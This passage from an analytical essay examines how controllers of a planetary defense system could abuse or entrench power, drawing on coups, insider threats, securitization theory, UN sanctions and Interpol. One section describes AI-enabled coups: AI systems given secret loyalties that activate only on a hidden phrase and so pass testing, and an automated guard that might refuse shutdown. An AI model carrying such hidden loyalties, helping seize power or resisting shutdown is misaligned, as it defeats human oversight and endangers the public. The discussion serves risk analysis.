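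Palace guards help their leaders more often than the famous cases suggest. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader. Having guard units stationed nearby helped the leader.

Even so, one success every 38 years is a chance of about 26 in 1,000 each year, roughly 30 times the limit of 0.9 in 1,000 in the first section's example.

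Coups happen mostly in poor or unstable countries, and rich, long-established democracies have had almost none, so a shield's owners could argue that their risk is below average. But even a perfect record would be too short to prove that the risk is low enough. Suppose 25 democracies each went 75 years without a successful coup, for a total of 1,875 years. Under a standard statistical rule, if something has never happened in *n* tries, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 3/*n*. Here that is 1.6 in 1,000 per year, which is still too high. The true risk might be far lower, but the record could not prove it. Those armies also lacked the power to rule the world, so their officers had less to gain from a coup than those controlling a shield would.

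### One person on the inside

Even a single insider can do serious damage without the group that a coup needs. On October 31, 1984, two bodyguards shot and killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi at her home in New Delhi. Both were Sikhs, and in June she had sent the army into the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. Security officials had moved Sikh guards away from her after the raid, but she insisted on having them back. The killers gained no power, and her son Rajiv became prime minister the same day.

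In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins had helped the FBI analyze the letters. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case against him. In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

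If the FBI was right, a man whose job was to protect people from anthrax used it to kill them. Investigators suggested that he wanted to save his struggling vaccine program. The attacks did lead the government to spend far more on biodefense, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs. An insider with that motive would be especially hard to deter because his program would benefit more from a more frightening attack.

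Nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw on both cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organizations, that background checks will catch every dangerous person, that colleagues will report warning signs, or that insiders will not conspire. Gandhi's guards had arranged to be on duty together, so a rule requiring two guards at each post would not have saved her.

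A rule that two people must act together protects much less well if they might conspire. Suppose 500 people could each misuse a shield alone, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is 5 in 1,000, which is more than five times the limit in the first section's example. If the shield instead requires both members of a pair to act, and their intentions are unrelated, the risk falls to about one in 40 million. But if one would-be attacker in 100 finds a willing partner, the risk is one in 20,000, or 2,000 times as high. The rule would still be worth having, because that risk is within the limit.

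Most corrupt insiders probably want money more than power. According to Premium Times' *How Police Officer Guarding Villa Gates Scammed Alleged Coup Plotters* (2026), a police officer guarding the gates of Nigeria's presidential villa allegedly helped coup plotters inspect the site in advance and profited from giving them false hope. An insider who takes bribes may also cheat whoever pays them, but the design of a planetary defense system should not depend on that.

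### When the guards are machines

The bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi could not have governed India, because governing takes the cooperation of thousands of people who can refuse. The August 1991 coup against Gorbachev failed partly because the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all 50 go along is 8%. If automation reduces the number to five, the chance rises to 77%. These figures assume that officers decide independently, which real officers do not. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they tend to join whichever side they expect to win, which would explain why Niger's army sided with the guard. When a coup looks likely to succeed, refusals may be rarer than the arithmetic suggests.

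Automation also changes the result of McMahon and Slantchev's game. A general who does not have to recruit other officers faces less risk of exposure, which lowers *c*. In the earlier example, where *c* was 0.30, an enemy about 83% as strong as the army was enough to keep the general loyal, but if *c* falls to 0.10, the enemy would have to be four and a half times as strong.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, and identify three main dangers. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone involved in building an AI system might give it a loyalty that stayed hidden until the system controlled weapons or other important functions. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.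 The report is mostly about seizing a single country, but they think that "similar dynamics could allow someone to take over the world".

Secret loyalties built into machines have no close equivalent among human guards, because one hidden change could make every copy disloyal at once. A plotter has to win over soldiers one at a time, and any of them might reveal the plot. Machines do have the advantage that engineers can test them, for example by giving a copy thousands of simulated orders to attack a parliament. But a system whose secret loyalty appears only when it receives a secret phrase could pass every test that did not include the phrase.

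The report proposes safeguards for both developers and governments:

- Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent groups should test whether they do.
- Auditors should look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code.
- Strong computer security should stop insiders from tampering with models or using versions without safeguards.
- Developers should give several independent groups access to powerful AI, so that none has a monopoly.
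- Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup.

Some of these conflict with developers' habits. Companies often keep versions of a model that will do whatever the user asks, for research and testing. An Alignment Forum commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that companies could instead retrain a model for each test and delete it afterwards.

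At least one company, Anthropic, has adopted the idea of refusal. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and that an AI system should be able to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or an official can. The constitution states what Anthropic wants from its own models, and would not protect anyone from a model that someone else had trained to obey.

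A machine that can refuse orders also has to judge which orders are lawful, and coup leaders rarely admit to breaking the law. In Guinea-Bissau, N'Canha said the officers were acting against a plot to manipulate the election. An automated guard would have had to decide within hours whether to accept his claim. If it could refuse the president on its own judgment, it might also refuse an order to shut down, and people would then have the same problem controlling the machine that they now have with generals.

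The safeguards might also give someone an excuse to seize control. On LessWrong, a reader of *AI-enabled coups* described a cynical scenario in which leaders respond to the danger by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies, or by racing faster against China. The reader did not endorse this view, but it fits the history of palace guards, which many rulers filled with friends in the name of security. Someone replied that only one person or small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone who tries will lose. This gives most people a good reason to prefer shared safeguards, though it may not persuade whoever is already ahead.

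In planetary defense, the value of human refusal depends on how much time people have to decide. In the earlier plague example, the teams that seal buildings have an hour to ask why they are sealing a parliament. When an interceptor has 15 seconds to fire, nobody has time to refuse. People could still refuse to change the interceptor's rules if every change took several days and needed approval from many officials in different places. But in a real attack, an urgently needed change would take just as long.

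## Who has the power to declare an existential threat?

Soldiers who would refuse to join a coup may still attack people whom their government calls a mortal danger. A leader who decides what counts as such a danger may therefore not need to win the soldiers over. Political scientists use securitization theory to study how leaders make claims of mortal danger and why people accept or reject them.

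### How something becomes a matter of survival

Securitization means presenting something as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside the normal rules. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver compared it to making a promise or naming a ship, which people do by saying the words. An official who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and that it is hard to keep them from using this power for their own ends.

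Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They described four elements:

- The securitizing actor makes the claim. This is usually a president, minister or general, though campaigners can try too.
- The referent object is whatever the actor says must survive, such as a state, a nation or a species.
- The audience accepts or rejects the claim.
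- The extraordinary measures are what the actor wants permission to do, such as conscripting people, keeping secrets or suspending rights.

An actor declaring an existential threat typically claims that nothing else will matter unless people deal with the problem, and then offers a way out. If the audience rejects the claim, the securitization has failed and the actor has made only a "securitizing move", according to E-International Relations.

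The Iraq war shows that the success of a threat declaration can depend on which audience has to accept it. President George W. Bush said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that threatened the United States and its allies. Congress authorized the use of force in October 2002. The UN Security Council never agreed to an invasion, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons.

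The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. An engineered plague and an imaginary one can both lead to emergency measures if the right people believe in them.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde usually prefer desecuritization, which means returning an issue to normal politics, where people can argue about it and compromise. They regard securitization as a failure to handle a problem by ordinary means, but accept that it is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a state faces an implacable aggressor.

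This preference grew out of the Cold War in Europe. Wæver points out that Western governments felt safe from their own citizens and worried mainly about Soviet armies. Communist governments feared their citizens, so they came to see almost any contact between their societies and the West as dangerous. The board of scientists in the plague example widened its definition of a threat in much the same way.

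Some Western politicians responded by making the Communist governments feel safer. The West German leader Willy Brandt spoke of stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it. If the East had less to fear from the West, its rulers would have fewer excuses for treating human rights or foreign contacts as threats. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!"

The Communist governments of Eastern Europe had lacked public support long before they collapsed in 1989. Wæver argues that the change in 1989 was a loss of support within the elite. In earlier crises, a new leader had taken over and called for order, and officials had supported him. In 1989 nobody wanted to call for order. Wæver describes this as the failure of a speech act, but admits that the collapse surprised him too, so the theory explains it better than it predicted it.

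He also doubted that security language suits dangers that nobody intends. That language developed around conflicts between opposing wills, and using it tends to put the state in charge of the response. An asteroid is a clear case of an unintended danger. The two UN-endorsed groups that responded to asteroid 2024 YR4 claimed no emergency powers.

### Schmitt and the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that every political order needs someone who decides when the normal rules stop applying. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922, translated by George Schwab). By "exception" he meant an emergency so extreme that the existing legal order has to give way.

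Schmitt argued that nobody can list existential emergencies in advance or specify what dealing with them will require, so a constitution can at most name who may act. If that person can decide, without effective checks, both that there is an emergency and what to do about it, he is the real ruler, whatever the constitution says about parliaments and courts.

Germany's 1919 constitution tried to limit this power. Article 48 let the president use armed force to restore order and suspend seven listed rights, but parliament could make him stop. Most lawyers thought he could set aside only the articles that protected those rights. Schmitt replied that the list limited which rights the president could suspend but not what else he could do. According to Schwab, Schmitt wanted President Hindenburg to use his powers in 1932 to save the state from extreme parties, including the Nazis. In February 1933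 Hindenburg instead used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties for Hitler's government, and Schmitt joined the Nazi Party that spring.

Schmitt and the securitization theorists both think that declaring an emergency is an act of power and that no rule can settle in advance whether an emergency exists. They differ mainly over the audience's role. Schmitt thinks the decision counts because the sovereign made it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde think an official makes a claim that other people can refuse, so the official never holds all the power. Wæver's earlier statement that elites define security by declaring it is closer to Schmitt's view.

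Schmitt and the securitization theorists also value emergencies differently. Schmitt thought the emergency revealed the essence of the state's authority and wrote that the exception "is more interesting than the rule", while the securitization theorists want fewer emergencies.

Schmitt's point that emergencies are unpredictable gives designers of a planetary defense system a difficult choice. If they fix the list of threats, an attacker can invent one that isn't on it. If they let someone add to the list at short notice, that person is close to being sovereign in Schmitt's sense, even without commanding any soldiers.

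### When a sensor replaces the speech

None of these theorists was writing about planetary defense, so applying their ideas to it is an inference. The four elements fit the earlier example of the plague shield fairly well:

| Element | In the plague shield |
|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The board that keeps the list of dangerous organisms |
| Referent object | Everyone the plague could infect |
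| Audience | The governments that approved the shield, perhaps decades ago |
| Extraordinary measures | Sealing and sterilizing a building |

A leader who wants to quarantine a city normally has to explain why, and people may not believe the explanation. In the plague shield, a match with the list is enough to send the teams, and nobody has to make a speech justifying it. The governments consented when they approved the system, and nobody asks them again.

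Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde write that when a danger persists, people stop arguing about whether it is urgent. In the Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, a politician need only mention the dikes to convey urgency. The three scholars use the term "package legitimization" for cases such as a spy agency's secret budget. Once the public accepts that the agency needs one, the agency does not have to justify each secret project. A shield would extend this advance approval from spending money to destroying or detaining things.

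Automation would also remove a risk that restrains leaders. Wæver observes that anyone who declares a security problem raises the stakes and takes a risk, because the declaration may fail. A president who calls a false alarm in public can lose an election. A board that quietly adds an organism to a list takes a much smaller risk, and the software that finds a match is exposed to no such risk.

Responsibility may also be harder to assign. Vuori, a securitization theorist who defends the focus on speech, argues that this focus keeps responsibility with the people who "speak security". If a shield seals the wrong building, the board can say it only kept the list, the engineers can say they only built the sensors, and the duty officer can say the system reported a match.

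One advantage of advance approval is that rules written in calm times could be more careful than a decision made in a crisis. Legislatures can spend years debating a list of organisms, with scientists criticizing every entry, whereas a frightened parliament may approve a leader's emergency measures overnight. But this advantage holds only if changes to the list get the same scrutiny as the original.

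### Who listens and who cannot speak

Stritzel (2007) calls securitization theory one of the most important and controversial contributions to recent debates about security. He quotes a definition of securitization as a successful speech act that creates a shared understanding, but the definition does not specify who must share it.

Thierry Balzacq argued in "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005) that saying the word "security" does little by itself. Whether it persuades anyone depends on the speaker's standing, the audience's experience and what is happening at the time. People would have been more receptive to a warning about a new virus in 2021 than in 2018.

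Balzacq also distinguished formal support, such as a vote in parliament, from the moral support of the public. A planetary defense system might need formal support only once, when governments sign the treaty that creates it. It could then keep running for decades after most people had stopped believing in the danger.

Lene Hansen worried about people who cannot declare a threat. She named her article "The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma" (2000) after Hans Christian Andersen's mermaid, who gives up her voice to become human. Hansen's main example was women in Pakistan at risk of honor killings. Asking for help could expose them to more violence, and a woman who reported a rape risked prosecution for sex outside marriage. Dangers that silence their victims will not be treated as security problems if a threat has to be spoken before it counts.

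People living under a captured shield could face the same difficulty. They would most need to say that the shield itself threatens them, but once the board of scientists has classed campaigning against its budget as a threat, anyone who says this in public may become a target.

These critics leave open when an emergency declaration is right. Nyman, in *What is the value of security?*, describes the dispute over whether security is a good thing as, at heart, a debate about ethics. Rita Floyd offered a set of tests in *The Morality of Security* (2019), modeled on the old theory of just war. Starting a securitization is just only if:

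- there is a real existential threat, whatever people believe about it;
- the thing under threat deserves protection because it serves basic human needs;
- the actor sincerely intends to protect it;
- the expected good outweighs the expected harm;
- emergency measures have a better chance of success than the alternatives.

Floyd adds that the measures must be aimed at the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. When the threat is over, the actor must say so publicly and withdraw the measures.

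The test that weighs good against harm is close to the inequality in the first section. Floyd's rule about ending is harder for a shield to satisfy, because the authority to impose quarantines is meant to last as long as people can make plagues, even though each quarantine can end when the building is clean. Her first test is also hard to apply unless people outside the shield have their own sensors.

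### Threats that nobody declares

Leaders might declare too few threats as well as too many. In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd later argued that under some conditions emergency measures are morally required as well as permitted.

Dangers to the whole of humanity are especially easy to neglect. Buzan and Wæver (2009) note in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* that their theory had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily see one another as threats. It is much harder to find an audience for a claim that everybody is in danger, because there is no world parliament or electorate to accept it.

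Macrosecuritization is securitization on a large scale, in which a claim about something bigger than any one state ties many smaller security claims together. During the Cold War, governments on both sides could present a local strike or a border dispute as part of a worldwide struggle. Someone who controlled a planetary defense system could do the same, as the foreign minister did in the quarrel over fishing rights.

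In a 2023 University of Toronto dissertation, Nathan Sears argued that macrosecuritization depends on agreement among the great powers, which often breaks down because each comes to see the danger in terms of its own national security. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits this explanation, since each government feared the other's bombs more than it feared atomic weapons in general.

The number of powers that must agree greatly affects the risk of missing a real threat and the risk of accepting a false one. Suppose five powers judge each alleged threat independently, and each recognizes a real threat 80% of the time and wrongly accepts a false one 20% of the time.

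| Rule for declaring a threat | Real threats declared | False threats declared |
|---|---|---|
| One power decides alone | 80% | 20% |
| Any three of the five must agree | 94% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring three of the five powers to agree reduces both false alarms and missed threats. Unanimity almost eliminates false alarms but misses two out of three real threats, and one of those could be a plague capable of killing everybody. The advantage of majority voting disappears if all five powers rely on the same sensors and always reach the same conclusion. Rival powers may also vote according to who raised the alarm.

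Countries can sometimes deal with a planetary danger without declaring an emergency. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an ordinary treaty that every UN member has since joined, phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That problem was unusually manageable because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Such a treaty would do less to stop a single person making a plague in secret.

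### A warning about human survival

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about AI. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

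In securitization theory's terms, 青原 identifies a referent object, humanity, and an existential threat to it, but proposes few extraordinary measures. Its proposals include sharing safety technology, setting red lines and helping poorer countries build their own AI. Each country would choose its own form of regulation. Because the great powers distrust one another, they would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. The essay does not call for slowing AI development.

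青原 also criticizes other governments for securitizing AI, accusing "individual countries" of stretching national security too far and using export controls to split the AI industry. 青原 thus supports treating AI as a danger to humanity but objects when a rival country treats it as a danger to its own security. The argument may be sincere, but it also serves China's interests, since American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips.

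On November 27 the journal's website split much of the essay between two articles. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which covers the challenges, repeats the warning about human survival. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), which covers the remedies, calls for keeping AI under human control but does not mention survival.

Little has followed the essay so far. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after it appeared, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

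Chinese AI companies do not seem to have treated it as an order to stop. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". That process could lead to the explosion 青原 describes.

Citing the World Bank, 青原 also writes in the essay that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and that many developing countries have little say over which issues reach the agenda. These countries could suffer from a dangerous AI system, or from the measures taken against it, without having helped declare the threat. 青原 wants countries to build systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but does not specify who would decide that a warning was serious enough to act on.

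## Can control over the definition of a threat be taken back?

Anyone who decides which warnings are serious may eventually decide in their own favor. The resulting harm depends largely on whether others can still overrule or replace them.

### How lock-in works

The board of scientists in the plague example protected itself by classing its own removal as a threat. That would not have been enough if another country had sent its own sterilizing teams to defend the legislators.

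The board would therefore want to suppress rival shields, and it could use the existing rules as an excuse. A laboratory that can recognize a plague usually keeps samples of it, so a rival's laboratories would match the board's list and the teams could sterilize them.

The board would also control most of the evidence against it. If it falsely reported a plague in a newspaper's offices, the teams would sterilize the building, and nobody could take a second sample to disprove the report.

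These moves reinforce one another. Suppose that removing the board in a given year requires proof of abuse, freedom to organize and a force strong enough to act. If each has an independent 50% chance of being available, the board has a 1-in-8 chance of losing power each year and lasts eight years on average. If the board cuts each chance to 10%, it lasts a thousand years on average. This does not change *c*, the yearly probability of capture in the first section's inequality, but it makes *M*, the harm from capture, about 125 times as large. Suppressing rivals would also remove the freer countries whose example, in Caplan's view, makes officials lose faith in their own regime.

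No existing institution has this much power. But several can declare threats on behalf of many countries, and governments have had decades to learn how to abuse these institutions.

### The Security Council

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a term the Charter does not define. The Council has applied it to apartheid South Africa's arms purchases, Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Once it finds a threat, the Council can order sanctions or authorize force, and UN members must carry out its binding decisions.

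A determination needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of those five countries can block the abolition of the veto, because an amendment to the Charter takes effect only if two-thirds of the UN's members ratify it, including all five. Each could also veto the Council recommendation needed to expel it from the UN.

One government has lost a permanent seat on the UN Security Council against its will. In 1971 the General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing, instead of the one in Taiwan, as China's representative. Taiwan's government had a veto in the Council but not in the Assembly, where every country has one vote. The Assembly treated the matter as a question of who spoke for China, so nobody had to amend the Charter. If no other body could decide who lawfully controlled a planetary defense system,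 its controllers would be harder to remove than Taiwan's government was.

The Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi worried about how far the Council might stretch its idea of security. In "The Police in the Temple" (1995), he compared the Council to the police and the Assembly to a temple where countries argue about justice. After the Cold War, the Council had begun to treat human rights and criminal trials as security matters. Koskenniemi thought that a small, secretive body dominated by great powers might be suited to keeping order, but not to deciding what was just. In a related article, *Oikeusnormit ja kollektiivinen turvallisuus* ("Legal Norms and Collective Security", 1995), he valued law as a culture of openness and accountability, which he thought the Council badly needed in its daily work.

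The veto does more to protect the five permanent members from the Security Council than to let one of them rule through it. In 2022 Russia blocked a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, but it could not have persuaded the Council to declare Ukraine the threat. The Council also has no army of its own, so it depends on governments to carry out its decisions. Almost nothing in the Charter makes it respond automatically, so it can choose not to act.

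### The terrorism sanctions list

The Council has faced fewer constraints in acting against individuals. In 1999 it began imposing sanctions on the Taliban, and it soon extended them to Al-Qaida. Any government could propose a name for the sanctions list to a committee of all 15 Council members, and the name was added unless a member objected within a set time, at first 48 hours. Every country then had to freeze the person's assets and stop the person from crossing its borders, all without a hearing. Removing a name also required the whole committee to agree, so any one member could keep someone on the list.

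Governments could use such a list against their own opponents. In 2002, with support from China and the United States, the committee listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group. China has since cited the group to justify repressing Uyghurs in general. In 2020 the United States dropped the group from one of its own terrorism lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed, but the UN listing stayed in place.

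Pressure from courts outside the UN helped change the system. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the UN sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European regulation as it applied to him, because he had been given no chance to see or answer the evidence. The judges ruled only on European law and claimed no power over the Security Council, but the Council relies on such laws to carry out its sanctions.

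The European Commission then gave Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the ruling and found that none of the allegations justified the sanctions. The UN committee had removed him from the list nine months earlier, after he had spent 11 years on it.

In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, whom the United Nations describes as independent and impartial, to review requests for removal from the list. Until the Council strengthened the office in 2011, a divided committee left people on the list. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council.

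By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 of these cases and granted 72, which took 67 people and 28 organizations off the list, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a credible basis for the listing today, so these removals do not show that governments had listed all of them dishonestly. The figures cover only those who applied, and the Ombudsperson suspects that low awareness of the procedure keeps requests down.

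The office depends on the organization it is supposed to check. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, worked as a consultant whose contract depended on the UN budget. When travel money ran out, he had to postpone interviews with an applicant and a witness. In a speech published by the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023), he said these arrangements did not fully guarantee the office's independence, although nobody had ever tried to influence him. In March 2025 he announced that he would resign in October.

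The Ombudsperson's post had already been vacant from August 2017 until at least February 2018, as the UN Office of the Ombudsperson reported at the time. The office's current mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. Governments that wanted to weaken the office could leave it without money or an Ombudsperson, without having to abolish it.

People who win power may not need an Ombudsperson to get off the list. Ahmed al-Sharaa was on it when he led the rebels who overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. Eleven months later, when he was Syria's president, the Council removed him from the list by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining, according to the United Nations (2025).

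### Interpol's notices

Interpol lets police in 196 countries ask one another for help. A red notice is a request to all of them to find a person and hold them for possible extradition, and a "diffusion" is a similar request to selected countries. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but each request begins with the requesting government's own account of the facts.

About 86,000 Interpol red notices are in circulation, and fewer than 10% are public, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes*, an investigation with the BBC based on leaked files. Russia had the most, with 4,817 in September 2024. That year, Interpol's review body examined 194 files linked to Russia and found that nearly half broke the rules.

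Some requests closely resemble the lock-in mechanism. In early 2024, Interpol blocked 14 Russian requests before they went out, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. Seven were for judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin the year before. Russia was asking police worldwide to treat the people judging its president as criminals. The requests failed because Interpol, not Russia, decided which names to circulate.

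When Interpol tightens one check, a government may find a way around it. Interpol was already supervising Belarus more closely when Belarus reported the car of Veronika Tsepkalo, an opposition activist, as stolen. In August 2024 police arrested her as she was about to drive from Albania into Greece. Disclose reports that Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database nearly two months after the tactic became known.

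The review body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, received a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024. It found that the data broke the rules in about 60% of cases where people requested deletion (McHenry and Kamara, 2025, *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*). Some files failed only because the police bureau that had supplied them never replied. The commission cannot decide whether an accusation is true, only whether the file meets Interpol's rules.

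Bromund's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* (2026) reports that the share of files that passed rose from 26% in 2022 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. Part of the improvement came from police bureaus answering more often, so abuse may not have fallen much. Because the figures cover only people who complained, they do not show that 60% of all notices are improper.

Even a quick correction can come too late. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had left China, in July 2021 because of a Chinese red notice. Interpol canceled the notice the following month but could not make Morocco release Hasan, who spent 43 months in jail, according to Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*.

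Interpol has since given the commission more staff and an online system for handling requests. A wider review of the commission's statute is under way, and in July 2026 Interpol's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* invited outside groups to comment. But Interpol still does not publish how many notices each country issues or which countries it has disciplined. It told Tatlow that confidentiality encourages countries to cooperate and avoids politicizing the process. Disclose found that Interpol had recently eased its checks on Russia.

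Interpol's powers are growing. At a Hong Kong meeting that ended in December 2026, its members voted unanimously for a Silver Notice to trace criminal assets, according to INTERPOL (2026). Ben Keith, a lawyer who specializes in Interpol cases, told Tatlow that this notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and is "easier to get and harder to remove". He fears that banks will freeze the accounts of dissidents, who may go bankrupt before anyone reviews their cases.

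National courts could offer another way to challenge such abuse, but organizations like Interpol often have legal immunity. *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) urges members to turn down a new agreement that it argues would help autocratic governments persecute exiles. McHenry told Interpol's members that the commission has to provide an effective remedy partly to safeguard that immunity. Pressure from outside courts can therefore improve an internal review, as it did at the UN, but that pressure weakens if the courts can no longer hear a case.

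### Emergency powers

Within a country, a state of emergency gives a leader temporary powers to deal with a threat, and often the same leader declared the threat. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 onward to examine whether democracies are more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), covered the years to 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

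That is a relative figure. If an ordinary democracy had a 2% chance of beginning to erode in a given year, the chance under an emergency would be about 3.2%. Over ten years, the chance would be 28% instead of 18%, so most democracies would still not begin to erode.

The comparison cannot show how much of the difference the emergencies caused. A war or economic crisis may lead a government to declare an emergency and may also damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make it worse.

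In the 1970s, India's government abused its power to define a threat, and the abuse was later reversed. In June 1975 a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Less than two weeks later, her government declared an emergency because of "internal disturbance". It jailed opponents, censored the press and amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the declaration. This gave the government control over what counted as a threat and over much of the evidence.

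But Gandhi called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. Her own censorship may have hidden the public's anger from her. In 1978 the new parliament replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency. It also made every declaration subject to parliamentary approval within a month and renewal every six months.

This did not end the use of emergency powers against political opponents. The Israel Democracy Institute points out that emergency measures, followed by a constitutional change, effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018 and 2019.

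### Which safeguards would survive automatic enforcement?

People recovered some control in these cases because those who defined the threat still depended on others. Gandhi needed voters, or at least thought she did, and the Security Council needed European governments to freeze Kadi's money. A planetary defense system that could act anywhere without local help would remove much of that dependence.

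| Safeguard | Where it helped | With automatic, global enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Outside courts | European judges annulled the sanctions on Kadi | Would work only if the system could not act without obeying the court |
| Independent evidence | Leaked files exposed misuse of Interpol | Could survive if other people kept their own sensors |
| Refusal to cooperate | Police can decline to act on a red notice | Almost entirely lost |
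| Expiry dates | India made emergencies lapse unless parliament renewed them | Could survive if the controllers could not change the deadline |

Losing people's ability to refuse orders would matter most because courts rely on it too. European judges could help Kadi because European officials obeyed them instead of the UN committee. If the committee had been able to freeze accounts everywhere itself by computer, the same judgment would have had little effect. To have the same power over a shield, a court would need to hold something like a cryptographic key that the shield required to fire.

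Independent evidence does not stop anyone by itself. It may persuade the shield's operators to disobey, but only if they still take part in the decision. Evidence is also hard to obtain when governments own it. The Ombudsperson has needed 22 agreements or arrangements with governments to access classified information.

The advantage of an expiry date is that the controllers' authority ends unless it is renewed. The sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no such date. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease them, but the United States and Britain could veto any change, a problem that the American lawyer David Caron called the "reverse veto". The main sanctions lasted until 2003, after the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq.

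Suppose each of five powers has an independent 30% chance of wanting to continue a measure that has outlived its purpose. If all five must agree to end it, it has an 83% chance of continuing. If it expires unless all five renew it, the chance is about 0.2%.

The same rule can end protection that people still need. If each of the five powers has a 90% chance of supporting renewal, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse and the shield will switch off. An attacker might bribe or threaten one of them into refusing. A lapse of a few months would matter little for most asteroids, but it could be fatal if someone was waiting to release a plague.

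Expiry dates and appeals also help only if the shield's action can be reversed. Kadi could get his money back, and Hasan eventually left jail, though he could not recover the 43 months. The Council took al-Sharaa's name off the terrorism list after he overthrew Syria's government. If a shield had automatically killed everyone on the list, he would have died before either happened.

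## Can a member state seize a jointly owned system?

Expiry dates and appeals offer little protection if one member can take the equipment. Many states can share the votes over a defense system, but its weapons and control rooms must be on some state's territory. The atomic plan of 1946 would have spread its plants among several countries for this reason. A dozen years later, two American lawyers tried to protect an army in much the same way.

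### A world army without a homeland
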